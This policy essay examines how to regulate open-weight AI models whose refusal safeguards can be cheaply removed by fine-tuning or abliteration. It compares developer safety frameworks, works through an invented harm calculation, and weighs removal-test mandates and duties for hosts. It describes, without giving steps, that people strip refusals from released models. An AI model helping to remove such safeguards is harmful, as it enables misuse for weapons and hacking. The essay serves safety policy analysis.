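Z.ai hasn't promised to follow these recommendations, which appeared in November 2026, about three months after it released GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues cite that release as an example of structured access, but it looks incomplete by their own standard because the model card doesn't report a removal test.

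| Framework | When risk is judged | Must the developer test removal? | If the safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Before and after safeguards | Yes for retraining, unclear for abliteration | No release unless risk falls to "moderate or lower" |
| OpenAI (2025) | Before and after safeguards | Dangerous ability yes, durability not explicitly | More safeguards or a different deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Before and after safeguards | Not in the criteria for accepting risk | Release only if remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on rival models |
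| Tse and colleagues | For the original and altered versions | Yes, as a recommendation | Restricted release or suspension |

### A developer that can repair its safeguards

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so it can fix a broken safeguard. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company was supposed to show that it would promptly find and fix jailbreaks of its more dangerous models. For example, Anthropic added a new filter to Claude Fable 5 when the model returned in July 2026. If Anthropic doesn't trust a model's safeguards, it can restrict the model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

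Anthropic can accept safeguards that sometimes fail because each failure can be short. The same safeguards would deserve much less credit in an open-weight model, where the first failure is permanent.

### The decision with a two-day safeguard

Suppose a developer finds that its new model crosses the threshold for biological weapons. On a made-up scale, a year of use without safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, and the developer's limit is 20. In tests, refusal training prevents 90% of the harm. The developer therefore assesses the risk at 10 units, which is below its limit, and approves the release.

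That assessment implicitly assumes that the refusals last all year. If *t* is the number of days they last and every misuser is willing to switch to a stripped copy, the expected harm over the year is

10 · *t* / 365 + 100 · (1 − *t* / 365)

The table compares a published model with a hosted one, assuming that misuse would otherwise occur at a steady rate. The last row uses the share of casual misusers (people who wouldn't look for a copy with its safeguards removed) from the earlier calculation of marginal risk.

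| Release | What happens to the refusals | Expected harm | Below the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | They hold all year | 10 | Yes |
| Hosted | One jailbreak defeats them for a week | 11.7 | Yes |
| Open weights | Someone removes them after two days | 99.5 | No |
| Open weights, 30% casual misusers | Someone removes them after two days | 72.7 | No |

The hosted model could go through five such weeks in a year and still stay below the limit. The open-weight model would stay below it only if its refusals lasted about 325 days or if 89% of misusers never looked for a copy with the refusals removed, and neither is believable for biological weapons.

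The numbers are invented, but the decision doesn't depend much on them. Even if refusals prevented 99% of the harm while in place, removing them after two days would still leave 99.5 units of harm, so training a model to refuse more reliably doesn't help unless the refusals also last longer.

A developer that accepted the two-day forecast would have to decide differently under each framework. Under Meta's rules, the model would keep its high rating, and Meta could host it but not publish its weights. OpenAI's advisory group would have no good argument for an open release unless OpenAI had filtered the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tse and colleagues' approach would put the model in the yellow or red zone.

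Google DeepMind's framework leaves the most room for approving an open-weight release. The company would have to accept that residual risk was almost as high as inherent risk, but it could still approve the release if similar models with few safeguards were already public. That may be the right decision, since another model with the same abilities would add little risk. But the company should then justify the release by the availability of those other models, rather than by its own model's refusal scores.

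### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet those duties. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires providers of openly licensed models in this category to evaluate the model, test it adversarially, track and report serious incidents, and maintain its cybersecurity.

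The Code also calls for safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Refusal training that lasts two days would seem to fail that standard for a model with public weights. However, providers largely set their own limits for acceptable risk, so a provider can comply without lasting refusals if its model stays within those limits when the refusals are removed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the Code. OpenAI chooses safety measures according to how it will release a model, and it records why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to record any reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This requirement could be useful for open-weight models. A developer who expects people to remove the refusals in two days would have to write that its justification will expire in two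 days, when it can no longer withdraw the model. Having to put this in writing would make it hard for the developer to publish the weights.

The rules are weaker for people who remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues explain that under the Code, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computing power as the main indicator of such a change, and set the threshold at a third of the amount used in the original training. Even Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's safeguards must have taken only a tiny fraction of the computing power that Z.ai used to train the model. Someone who removes safeguards would therefore normally stay far below the threshold, even though removing refusals may raise the risk more than a much larger amount of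 harmless retraining would.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses one document for both this law and the European Code, and counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Zhang finds that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about weapons and hacking risks, without prescribing technical measures. Forecasting that safeguards will last only two days would therefore change what an honest developer discloses in California, but probably not whether it may publish the weights.

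Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards. But as Zhang points out, they have no clear procedure for imposing such a restriction. A procedure would also need better tests than exist now, because an official who wants to block a release has to show that the model is dangerous enough to justify it.

### Requiring a removal test

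Hadley proposed that developers try to remove their own models' guardrails before release and publish the results. A law based on this proposal could take two quite different forms.

A law could require the safeguards to survive the test. Today that would effectively ban nearly all open-weight chat models, including harmless ones, because outside testers have defeated every refusal defence they have seriously attacked. It would also encourage developers to test against weak attacks, as some designers of tamper-resistant models seem to have done, perhaps unintentionally.

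Alternatively, a law could assume that safeguards will be removed and require the developer to measure what the model can do without them. It would then block a release only if the stripped model exceeded a danger limit. This seems much better, because a dangerous model would fail even if it refused reliably before its safeguards were removed, and a small model that knows little about weapons would pass even if its refusals could be removed in five minutes.

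Removing a model's safeguards takes few resources, but measuring what the model can do without them takes far more, particularly if the developer also has to train it to be more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues add that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal workings, because testers who can only send questions to a model can't find out what an attacker could do by changing it.

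Passing the test also would not prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission, made about its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, that ruling out the next danger threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. A law that required certainty would block the open release of every capable model, so lawmakers would have to decide how much doubt to accept. They could reasonably accept less doubt for open weights, which nobody can recall, than for a hosted model.

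### Scaling duties with ability

Most open-weight models are far below the danger thresholds, so it would be wasteful to put all of them through tests designed for the few that might be close. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models whose risky abilities approach or match those of the best models, open or closed.

Regulators could instead set a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is easier to check. Meta uses both criteria, treating a model as "frontier" if training took at least 10^26 operations or if the model is likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous area. A threshold based only on computing power would exclude a smaller model trained intensively on hacking. A threshold based on ability would include that model, but the developer would have to test it before anyone knew that it qualified.

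Cheap screening tests solve part of this problem. For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. It requires harder tests only if the success rate reaches 75% in at least one category. A model with a 13% chance of success per try would reach about 75% within ten tries, so the screen is fairly cautious. A law could require this kind of screen for every model above a modest size and reserve the expensive tests for models that fail it. For an open-weight model, the developer should screen a copy with refusals removed, because the original may pass only because it refused the challenges.

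### Duties for hosts

Governments can regulate parties other than the developer. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, divides the supply chain into developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and companies that build applications. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites and businesses that deploy models as the main places where anyone can still check users' identities or monitor use after the weights are released.

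Regulators could require companies that run models for customers, such as Abliteration, to block help with weapons and keep records. This would probably work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would do little about a copy of gpt-oss-20b with its safeguards removed, because that model is small enough to run at home.

Sites that store files are in a weaker position because they don't see how people use what they download. They could check uploads and require labels, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over when people upload altered versions. It is also unsettled who is responsible when someone alters a model for harmful purposes. A law that made sites liable for every file would push them to delete anything doubtful, including models that security researchers use legitimately. A duty to act on specific reports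 would be easier to meet, but harmful files would be removed more slowly.

### The case against new rules

The most practical objection is cost. OpenAI had a specialised training system, outside reviewers and its own biology tests for gpt-oss. A university or a small company has none of these, and if the law required the same study from everyone, only the largest developers could publish weights. That would weaken several benefits that Tse and colleagues list, such as competition and models for languages that big companies neglect. Screening would only partly solve this, since a small laboratory's strong model could fail the screen and need further tests that the laboratory can't afford. Government institutes could run those tests for small developers, if they had the staff.

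The rules could also create false confidence if a regulator's approval leads hospitals or banks to assume that a model is safe in ways nobody tested. A developer could also spend its safety budget on passing a required test when the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance on fixing software flaws that the model has found.

Another objection is that if one country demands removal tests, development would move to countries that don't. People everywhere could still download the models made there, so the first country would lose developers and influence without becoming much safer. Google DeepMind similarly says that some voluntary measures protect society only if all relevant companies adopt something similar. Zhang adds that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back.

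Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which is a serious problem for a rule that covers only one country's developers. There is some interest in rules in China, however. Staff at the Chinese company Z.ai helped write the recommendation that removal tests are necessary. Tse and colleagues also cite a Chinese national standards committee, TC260, which wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures are still well short of a binding test, and Z.ai may not want the recommendation to become law.

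Relocation is a much weaker objection to duties on hosts, because a country can apply them to any company that sells access to a model within its borders, wherever the developer trained it. A US rule of this kind would cover Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3, which has had its safeguards removed, even though the model's developer, Z.ai, is in Beijing. A removal test required only of American developers would not cover it.
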